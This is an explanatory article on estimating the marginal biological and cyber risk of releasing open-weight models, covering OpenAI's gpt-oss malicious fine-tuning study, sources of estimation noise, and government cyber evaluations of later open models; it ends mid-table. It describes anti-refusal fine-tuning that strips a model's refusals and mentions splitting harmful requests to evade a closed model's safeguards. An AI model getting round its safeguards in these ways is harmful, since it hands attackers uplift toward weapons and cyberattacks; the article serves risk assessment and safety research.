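# Sources of noise in estimating the marginal biological and cyber risk of an open-weight model release

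## What a marginal-risk estimate for an open-weight model is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output, so anyone who has them has the working model. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. Before a release, a developer may estimate its marginal risk, which is the expected harm beyond what would occur without the release. For the most capable models, this includes harm from biological weapons and cyberattacks that the model could help people develop or carry out.

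Such estimates are rough. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes work done as OpenAI prepared to release its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It calls its estimate noisy for four reasons: the choice of evaluations, differences in scaffolding (the software around a model during a test), random noise, and factors beyond evaluation scores. Each affects a different step in the reasoning from a test score to a judgement about harm.

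### Open weights and irreversible release

A developer can publish a model's weights and keep nearly everything else private. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a model's datasets, code and weights. Strictly, "open source" would require releasing more than the weights, and most models called open source are only open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to them. The developer can monitor those requests, block a user, fix a flaw for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

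None of that works once people hold their own copies, so a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or hosted elsewhere. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights soon leaked, in March 2023.

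A user with the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests, or until it is better at a dangerous task, and the developer will not see it happen. The estimate therefore has to cover the modified versions that users could make, rather than the model as shipped. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) tells developers to consider the whole distribution of these versions, including the worst that a well-resourced group could make. The developer also has to do this before release, because it cannot release the weights on trial and then take them back. A staged release recovers some of the information that a trial would have provided. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, report that the GLM-5.3 model went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a hosted service,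 and that its weights came out last.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Written out, the quantity is a difference between two expectations:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without the release

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model's capability, regardless of what else is available. For example, if a new model explains a laboratory technique exactly as well as a model that people downloaded last year, its absolute risk may be large while its marginal risk is close to zero. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for assessing openness, but the matter is less settled than that suggests because many small increases in risk can add up to a large total.

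Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the risk without the release. That risk is not zero, because attackers already have search engines, textbooks, older models and whatever they can get from closed ones. It also depends on what the developer would do instead. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that an open release can be compared with the present state of the world or with a more restricted release of the same model, and that the second comparison requires assessing how well the restrictions hold. Nobody can observe the harm both with and without the release, because the developer either releases the weights or does not, so one side of the comparison is always a guess.

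Expected harm breaks down further:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, borrowed from older high-risk industries. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, and breaks down the chance of success by the steps an attack must get through.

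Some invented figures show why the breakdown matters. Suppose attackers attempt a certain kind of cyberattack 40 times a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success does $100 million of damage. Expected harm is $40 million a year. A release that raises the chance of success to 1.5% brings expected harm to $60 million, so the marginal risk is $20 million a year. If the same model is also cheap and easy enough to run that attackers make 20 more attempts a year, expected harm rises to $90 million and the marginal risk to $50 million, even though the model's test scores are the same in both cases.

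A capability test score is mainly evidence about an attacker's chance of success, and only for the steps that resemble the test. Murray and colleagues use expert judgement to estimate the other two factors, attempts and damage. They pick a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), order its tasks by difficulty, and ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate each factor for an attacker who has that model, considering whether it would draw in less skilled attackers, let attackers try more often, or raise the damage. A score can therefore change the estimates of all three factors, but for attempts and damage the experts are inferring from the model's general ability, with little data to support them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when holding back an open model helps, treats equal benchmark scores as only one input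 to a release decision.

Multiplying the factors is only safe within one scenario. A hobbyist and an intelligence agency differ on every factor, so multiplying averages taken across both gives a wrong total. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in the cyber taxonomies they draw on, and choose a smaller set to model.

### What the tests measure

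A developer would most like to know a model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's ability to do a task. An uplift study measures this directly by comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. Murray and colleagues rate such studies among the most comprehensive evidence available, but they use benchmarks because uplift studies are expensive, cover one particular model and go out of date quickly.

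A benchmark in this field is usually a proxy evaluation, a harmless test of a skill thought to be needed for causing harm. In biology, a model might have to find the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol. In cybersecurity, it might attempt capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. A high score means that the model has a skill an attacker would want, but it does not establish that an attacker who lacks that skill would succeed with the model's help.

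Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples or tasks), tools and compute used to draw out a model's best performance. An evaluator who elicits badly gets a score below what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the best score an attacker could obtain minus the score the evaluator obtained. It matters a great deal for open weights because an attacker has unlimited time to close it. Some developers try to close it before attackers do through malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the evaluator privately trains the model further to estimate the worst it could be made to do.

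Basdevant and colleagues stress the difference between a model and the system built on it. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same weights may fail a long task when they can only answer in text, but complete it when a scaffold lets them run programs and retry after errors. Every score therefore measures a model together with a scaffold, even when a results table lists only the model.

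### The six steps of a full assessment

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for a complete analysis of marginal risk, based on threat modelling in computer security. The steps are to identify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, give evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend against the new risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They then used this framework to assess seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse. For cybersecurity they chose a 2023 report by Seger and colleagues on open-sourcing capable models, and for biology a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues on whether open weights would give wide access to pandemic agents.

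| Step | Seger and colleagues, on malware | Gopal and colleagues, on pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Broad; names no clear attackers | Clear: untrained individuals who obtain and create a pandemic pathogen |
| Existing risk | Absent | Absent |
| Existing defences | Some examples, little on how well they work | Some barriers, but not controls on raw materials or DNA synthesisers |
| Evidence of marginal risk | None; no comparison with the internet or closed models | None; no comparison with information on the internet |
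| Ease of defence | Brief; no estimate of how far it reduces the risk | Proposals such as liability and insurance, without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Calls the balance of attack and defence tentative, without analysing it for cybersecurity | No analysis |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The exception was a study of child sexual abuse material, where there was already evidence of open models in actual use. Kapoor and colleagues judged current research across the field "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but is not enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk.

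That finding is about evidence, but people sometimes cite it as a finding of low risk. Kapoor and colleagues did estimate a low marginal risk in one cyber case, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no malicious users were known to have succeeded at it with an open model. But their own demonstration used Llama 2, an open model, and a judgement based on what models of that time could do is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

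The complaint about missing comparisons still largely applies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear, and Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

The six steps cover only known threats and give no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, as their inventors acknowledge. They are useful here mainly because they show that a test score supplies only a small part of the estimate. The steps on existing risk and existing defences establish the expected harm without the release. Ease of defence, another step, can reduce the expected harm with it. Capability scores belong almost entirely to the step on evidence of marginal risk, so a developer that reports only scores leaves most of the other steps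 to the reader.

### From scores to a judgement

Within that step, developers tend to follow the same procedure. They choose tests and comparison models, which are existing models to measure the new release against. They elicit each model's capabilities, score the results, and subtract the comparison model's score from the new model's. Then they judge what the difference means for risk.

Evaluation choice affects the estimate when the developer picks the tests. A new model may lead on one test and trail on another, so the selection can decide the answer, and every proxy leaves out part of what an attack requires. Differences in scaffolding, fine-tuning and compute arise during elicitation. A developer knows its own model well and has strong reasons to draw out its full capability, but may run the comparison models with little adjustment. Random noise enters with the scores, and the difference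 between two scores includes the uncertainty of both. Factors beyond evaluation scores affect the final judgement. A developer who reads a difference in scores as a difference in risk has assumed, usually without writing it down, that the release leaves the number of attempts and the damage per success unchanged.

OpenAI's list does not include the choice of comparison models as a separate item, though it probably should. Those models represent the world without the release. The release will look more dangerous than it is if the developer leaves out the strongest model attackers can already get, and safer than it is if the developer includes a closed model whose safeguards keep attackers out.

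### Random and systematic error

"Noisy" is a loose word for all this. Statisticians usually keep "noise" for random error, which varies from one run to the next and averages out. Systematic error, or bias, pushes the result the same way every time. The measured difference between two models contains both:

measured difference = true difference + (bias in the new model's score − bias in the comparison model's score) + random error

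Random error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, so a test with four times as many such questions has about half the random error. Adding more data of the same sort does not reduce the bias.

Suppose two models would each solve 60% of a set of tasks under the best elicitation. The evaluator fine-tunes the new model until it reaches 60%, but uses only a plain prompt on the comparison model, which scores 52%. With 100 tasks, the random error on each score is typically about 5 percentage points, so the evaluator might reasonably call the models indistinguishable. With 10,000 tasks, the random error falls to about half a point, and the evaluator can confidently report that the new model is 8 points better, even though the two are equally capable.

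Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes bias that affects both equally. If the evaluator had under-elicited both models by 8 points, the difference would correctly have been zero, though both scores would have understated what an attacker could get. An estimate of marginal risk can therefore be accurate despite a shared error that would make an estimate of absolute risk badly wrong. Subtraction doesn't remove the bias that arises when the evaluator treats the models unequally.

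Of OpenAI's four sources, only random noise is strictly random error. Unequal elicitation and the omission of factors that scores do not capture, such as cost and ease of use, are systematic errors. Evaluation choice is partly random and partly systematic. If a developer could draw tests at random from every relevant skill, adding tests would average out the luck of the selection. In practice, the available tests tend to be harmless, short and easy to grade, so a tenth such test will miss much of what the other nine missed. The confidence interval reported with a score normally covers only the random error. To reduce the remaining error, an evaluator has to change the procedure by eliciting the comparison models as hard as the new one, using a different kind of test, or collecting evidence about attackers that no test of a model can supply.

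## The gpt-oss estimate of 2025

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion weights, works only with text, and fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested a near-final version of the larger model before its release. The model card covers the released version, so their paper and the card disagree in places.

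Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether gpt-oss was more capable than existing models in biology and cybersecurity, and how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores once outsiders had the weights. They relied on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe harms, for the final judgement on risk. A model reaches the framework's "High" capability level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get anyway, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology. No existing model had come close to High in cybersecurity.

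### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data, and has the infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers. The attacker can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit makes sense for an estimate of marginal risk, because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from the release of gpt-oss.

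These two kinds of attacker are less distinct than they sound. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker is probably limited more by a lack of expertise, data and money for failed runs than by the price of one successful run.

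The High threshold in biology concerns novices, who could not do this kind of fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and they use the results as an upper bound on the help a novice could get. But a novice might get that much help by downloading a version that someone more skilled had modified. People had already published versions of other open models with the refusals trained out. The assumed attacker is closer to the main threat in cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations.

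### Fine-tuning and comparison models

The team did two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. In anti-refusal training, they trained gpt-oss to stop declining harmful requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In domain-specific training, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in one field, training one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on security puzzles with a browser and a command line. Both kinds used the reinforcement-learning software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. The team did not expect a dramatic jump in general ability, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

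OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The last two came out during the testing. OpenAI also ran Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to gauge how much a browsing tool could add to an open model. OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning on any of these systems.

The closed comparison model was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a model that scores below o3 on the same tests is probably below High as well, provided the tests measure what High means. In biology, o3 also represented what attackers could get from closed models. Here Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse, reasoning that an attacker might trick the public version into answering or split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. They call this an upper bound. It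 assumes that o3's safeguards fail completely, which makes any risk that gpt-oss adds look smaller.

### Biology results

Wallace and colleagues ran four in-house biology tests, two of which came from work with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The expert baselines in the table combine figures from the study and the model card.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
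|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Find the error in a published laboratory protocol | 54%; median expert 42% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Within noise of all three |
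| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in a protocol that is not online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Significantly better than all three |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, OpenAI reports o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge as well. Because the one-point lead disappears between a near-final version of the model and the released one, it is best treated as a tie.

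TroubleshootingBench gives the clearest sign that the release added something. It is the only in-house test on which Wallace and colleagues report a statistically significant lead over all three open models. Both the original gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version had such a lead, so extra training cannot fully explain it. To create the test, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changing several steps if the procedure came from a publication, and then described what would happen if someone carried out a step wrongly. Models therefore could not have memorised the answers or looked them up. OpenAI had asked outside reviewers to comment on an early draft of the study, and they recommended a new protocol test free of published material. OpenAI adopted that recommendation, and TroubleshootingBench fits the description.

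Compared with human experts, the models did better at writing about biology than at working out why an experiment had failed. On Gryphon Free Response, the fine-tuned gpt-oss passed the expert baseline. On Tacit Knowledge, every model in the model card beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none reached 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would get. On ProtocolQA, none matched even the median expert, and on TroubleshootingBench all fell short of the 80th-percentile expert. The ProtocolQA baseline comes from only 19 scientists, and the TroubleshootingBench baseline from 12. Wallace and colleagues call the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA the 80th-percentile expert score, while OpenAI calls it the expert consensus.

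Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology from malicious fine-tuning to the end of refusals and to the browsing tool. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question, so a model that stops refusing improves on that test without learning any biology. In their first experiments, the model was weakest relative to experts at finding errors in protocols. They built extra training material for this skill, but the model still did not reach the expert baseline. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not improve performance on Tacit Knowledge.

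Wallace and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI had weakened gpt-oss by removing hazardous material from its original training data. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability, for which OpenAI had not cut back biology data in the same way. After anti-refusal training, the two models scored about the same on biology. The team takes this as a hint that an attacker could not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss more biology data. They did not test this directly, though, and they list as a limitation that further training on such data might bring gains beyond those they achieved.

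SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, tested the models on its own four benchmarks, which covered work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Experts average 22% on the full virology test, but that test includes questions with images, and the models took only the 101 questions that can be answered from text alone.

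SecureBio's wider assessment, which included longer tasks and experts manually trying to draw out dangerous answers, was less favourable to gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's summary in the model card, the fine-tuned model was generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 but behind o3 in reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, and OpenAI found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in its own follow-up comparisons. The 3-to-5-point lead is therefore over the strongest open model of a few weeks earlier.

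### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions, sorted by difficulty into high school, collegiate and professional levels, with some left unsorted. They trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks in which an attack takes many steps. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. They had no human baseline, but they expected a security professional to solve every range and most of the challenges.

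Training on the 264 challenges raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the original model's score. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, by 3 percentage points for the fine-tuned version according to OpenAI's model card. Wallace and colleagues report that all models scored 0% on the cyber ranges except in runs with hints, whereas OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any range even with hints.

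The team then also tried to raise the model's score by training it on successful solutions from a stronger model, and by having it propose several next actions at each step and pick the best. No extra method added more than four percentage points, and none brought gpt-oss to o3's level. Repeating each attempt many times would help, but the team extrapolated that solving three-quarters of the professional set would take hundreds of attempts per challenge.

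Wallace and colleagues could partly explain why fine-tuning did less in cybersecurity than in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so anti-refusal training had nothing to remove. Browsing also made little difference. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and what it found helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools, guessed at answers or abandoned promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. These weaknesses affect long tasks of any kind, and training on a few hundred puzzles was unlikely to fix them. The tests therefore don't show how the same fine-tuning would affect a model without those weaknesses.

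The cybersecurity half of the study has no open-weight comparison model. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as the only baseline, in its ordinary public version because it refused just 0.7% of the time. They explain that even the most capable released models were well below High in this field. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that gpt-oss was below High, and that it gave attackers little they could not already get as OpenAI customers, under whatever monitoring OpenAI applied. The results do not establish whether gpt-oss was better at attacks than existing open models. If it was, the release would have helped attackers who wanted to avoid monitoring.

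### A small risk and a noisy estimate

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the tests, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Overall, they believed the marginal risk was "small" but cautioned that the results behind this belief were "noisy". METR (2025), which evaluates advanced AI models and was one of the outside reviewers, examined the fine-tuning method but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights.

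Wallace and colleagues give four sources of noise:

- "Evaluation choice": how gpt-oss compares with other models and with human experts varies from test to test, and most of the tests are harmless proxies for steps thought to be bottlenecks.
- "Scaffolding differences": the team could not do malicious fine-tuning on every comparison model, though they expected most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss.
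- "Random noise": some confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, especially in the cybersecurity tests, so it is hard to say firmly that two models are comparable.
- "Factors beyond eval performance": the study treats scores as the only thing that determines marginal risk, but models could also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, or in how often they make things up.

The gpt-oss study separately lists reasons why its tests may not have reached the model's full capability. The training data was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were basic, although earlier research had found that dividing a task among several agents can raise performance. Some harmful capabilities also depend on knowledge that reinforcement learning may not supply. All of these would make the scores for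 gpt-oss too low. The four sources of noise concern the comparison with other models, and the study does not quantify any of them beyond the confidence intervals.

Wallace and colleagues do not quantify "small". Elsewhere in the study they call the marginal risk over existing open models "minimal", and they did not say beforehand how large a lead would count as significant. Readers can check that gpt-oss was close to the other models on most tests, but the study gives no standard for deciding whether its lead on TroubleshootingBench was acceptable. Wallace and colleagues also warn that marginal risk should not be the only test for a release, because a series of small steps could bring open models to High or beyond.

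The study later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the abstract of that version, Wallace and colleagues again reported that the fine-tuned model underperforms o3 and that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with open models. Neither abstract contains any scores. The substantive change is in the last sentence. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues had written that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the conference version, they wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited", although the tests did not measure harm.

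Newer open models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.3, have overtaken the three in the comparison. A developer who repeated the study in late 2026 would have to compare a new model with these, and a score that put gpt-oss ahead in August 2025 might now indicate no marginal risk.

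## How the result changes with the test chosen

Two models can look equally dangerous on one test and far apart on another. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can detect software vulnerabilities, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 (August 2026) scored 84.5% and Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

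Independent testers also find that models compare differently on different tests. In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published results on two cybersecurity tests: Cybench, a set of CTF tasks, and CVE-Bench, which uses known vulnerabilities in real software. GPT-5 and Opus 4 scored about the same on CVE-Bench, but GPT-5 led by 27 points on Cybench. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), two other closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, switch order between ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult CTF challenges.

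| Pair of models | Lead of the first model, in percentage points | Lead of the first model on another test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 | CyberGym: +0.7 | ExploitBench: −23.6 |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4 | CVE-Bench: −1.1 | Cybench: +26.6 |
| gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench: −8.3 | Cybench: +9.5 |
| gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528 | CVE-Bench: +6.2 | Cybench: +14.0 |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | ExploitBench: +16.5 | CTF-Archive: −4.9 |

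The gpt-oss rows partly fill a gap in OpenAI's study, which had no open-weight comparison model in cybersecurity. DeepSeek R1-0528 was already available when OpenAI released gpt-oss, and gpt-oss beat it on both tests, though by more on one than on the other. CAISI gives no standard errors for these scores, so the smaller lead may be partly due to chance.

### Between-test spread

A developer runs a handful of tests out of the many that could bear on the same threat. It helps to treat the tests it ran as a sample. For any pair of models:

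measured difference on one test = average difference over all relevant tests + that test's departure from the average + random error

The between-test spread is the standard deviation of those departures, which is roughly how far the true difference moves when an evaluator swaps one relevant test for another. If the evaluator averages the difference over several tests, the uncertainty in that average is:

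variance of the average = (between-test spread² + random error²) ÷ number of tests

Adding questions to each test reduces random error, but not the uncertainty from differences between tests, because a thousand more CTF puzzles still measure skill at CTF puzzles. Only adding different kinds of tests reduces that uncertainty.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives standard errors for nine tests. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 on all nine, by 1 to 36 points, with an average gap of 11.6 points. The standard deviation of the nine gaps is 13.8 points. Removing random error, assuming the two models' errors are independent, lowers it only to about 13.5 points, so nearly all of the spread is between tests.

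The standard error of the 11.6-point average is about 1 point if only those nine tests matter, and about 4.6 points if they are a sample from a larger set. In the second case, putting ten times as many questions in every test would reduce it to 4.5 points, while doubling the number of tests would reduce it to about 3.3.

The calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, the nine tests are not a random sample, so tests that are hard to build or grade are probably missing. Second, only two of the nine are about cybersecurity, while the rest cover software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 19 and 31 points on those two, and a spread estimated from two tests is little better than a guess. Most published assessments of a single threat also have too few tests to estimate the spread well.

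### AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open and closed models with two kinds of test. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, matches each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then counts the months between their release dates.

The larger set of tests had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with 3 to 10 years' experience and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about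 as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates an attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

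AISI summarises these results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. For GLM-5.2, the two figures come from two kinds of test, though they are easy to misread as the bounds of a confidence interval. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months on the cyber range, which puts it outside AISI's summary figures. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives both figures, but only the smaller one appears in its headline.

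AISI repeated the narrow tests with its full suite of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and found the same matching closed models. So the four-month figure is fairly stable for tasks of that kind, but the repeat did not reconcile it with the result on the range.

It is less clear why the gap grows on long attacks. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long plan, and it did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from the open models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because Anthropic sells closed models.

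Part of the effect could be arithmetic. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, another succeeds 90% of the time, and a run ends at the first failure. The models are 5 points apart on a single step, but over 32 steps the better one finishes 19% of its runs and the other finishes 3%. Real models can retry a failed step, so the numbers would differ, but a long test generally magnifies small differences in reliability.

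A later test by the company Vals showed a similar pattern. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of objectives in two simulated company networks, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model completed 27, a gap of 19 percentage points.

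### Kimi K3 and the choice of headline number

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together before the weights were published. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the leading US models' average score on ExploitBench.

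| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | about 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the range, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the range, of 10 runs | 1 | none reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3's results could support quite different headlines, depending on which one is reported. The model got three-fifths as far through the network as the leading models and scored two-fifths as high on ExploitBench. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result on that test, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. But it did complete a whole attack on a company network without human help, and every earlier model on the institutes' list of successes was closed.

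The first two rows of the table come from the same attempts at the same 41 tasks. ExploitBench awards partial credit for 16 different capabilities, starting with reaching the vulnerable code, so a model can score 32% without producing a full exploit. The 32 steps in the step count are also not equal units of work, according to TechInformed. The later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 is less than half the job.

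The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more for marginal risk than the comparison with closed models, because attackers could already download GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps on the range, but it produced no more full exploits. A developer worried about severe attacks on browsers would call the marginal risk close to zero, while one worried about small, badly defended company networks would point to the complete run, though one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of the true rate.

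The institutes chose these tests partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run. Their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider confidence interval than their estimates for the other models. Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on exploits, and The Decoder conjectures that its training data may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained it on the outputs of closed models, as a US official has alleged, that data would contain little exploit work, because the closed models' safeguards block it. A general test would then be a poor guide to Kimi K3's cyber ability.

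The comparison also became outdated quickly. Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A developer measuring complete exploits would have had an open-weight baseline of zero in July and about 12% by October.

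### What biology tests measure

Knowledge tests measure what a model knows or can work out from established science. For example, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers basic laboratory techniques, and World-Class Biology (WCB) contains research problems that need rare expertise. In protocol-debugging tests such as ProtocolQA, the model looks for a mistake in a written procedure, which contains much of the information it needs. Troubleshooting tests start from a failed experiment, and the answer often depends on experience that people seldom write down. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) as a test of troubleshooting. These categories overlap, since MBCT also includes some troubleshooting.

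A model trained on many papers might do well on tests of knowledge and badly on tests of troubleshooting. Newer agentic tests also require the model to use software tools over many steps and submit a finished design.

The developer Reflection ran all of these except protocol debugging on its first open-weight model, Beam, and on 12 other open-weight models. The results are in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026).

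| Test | Task | Questions | Beam's score | Rank among 13 | Lead over the best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | Routine molecular biology | 200 | 48.5% | 8 | −10.8 |
| WCB | Research problems, answered in writing | 96 | 37.9% | 8 | −10.1 |
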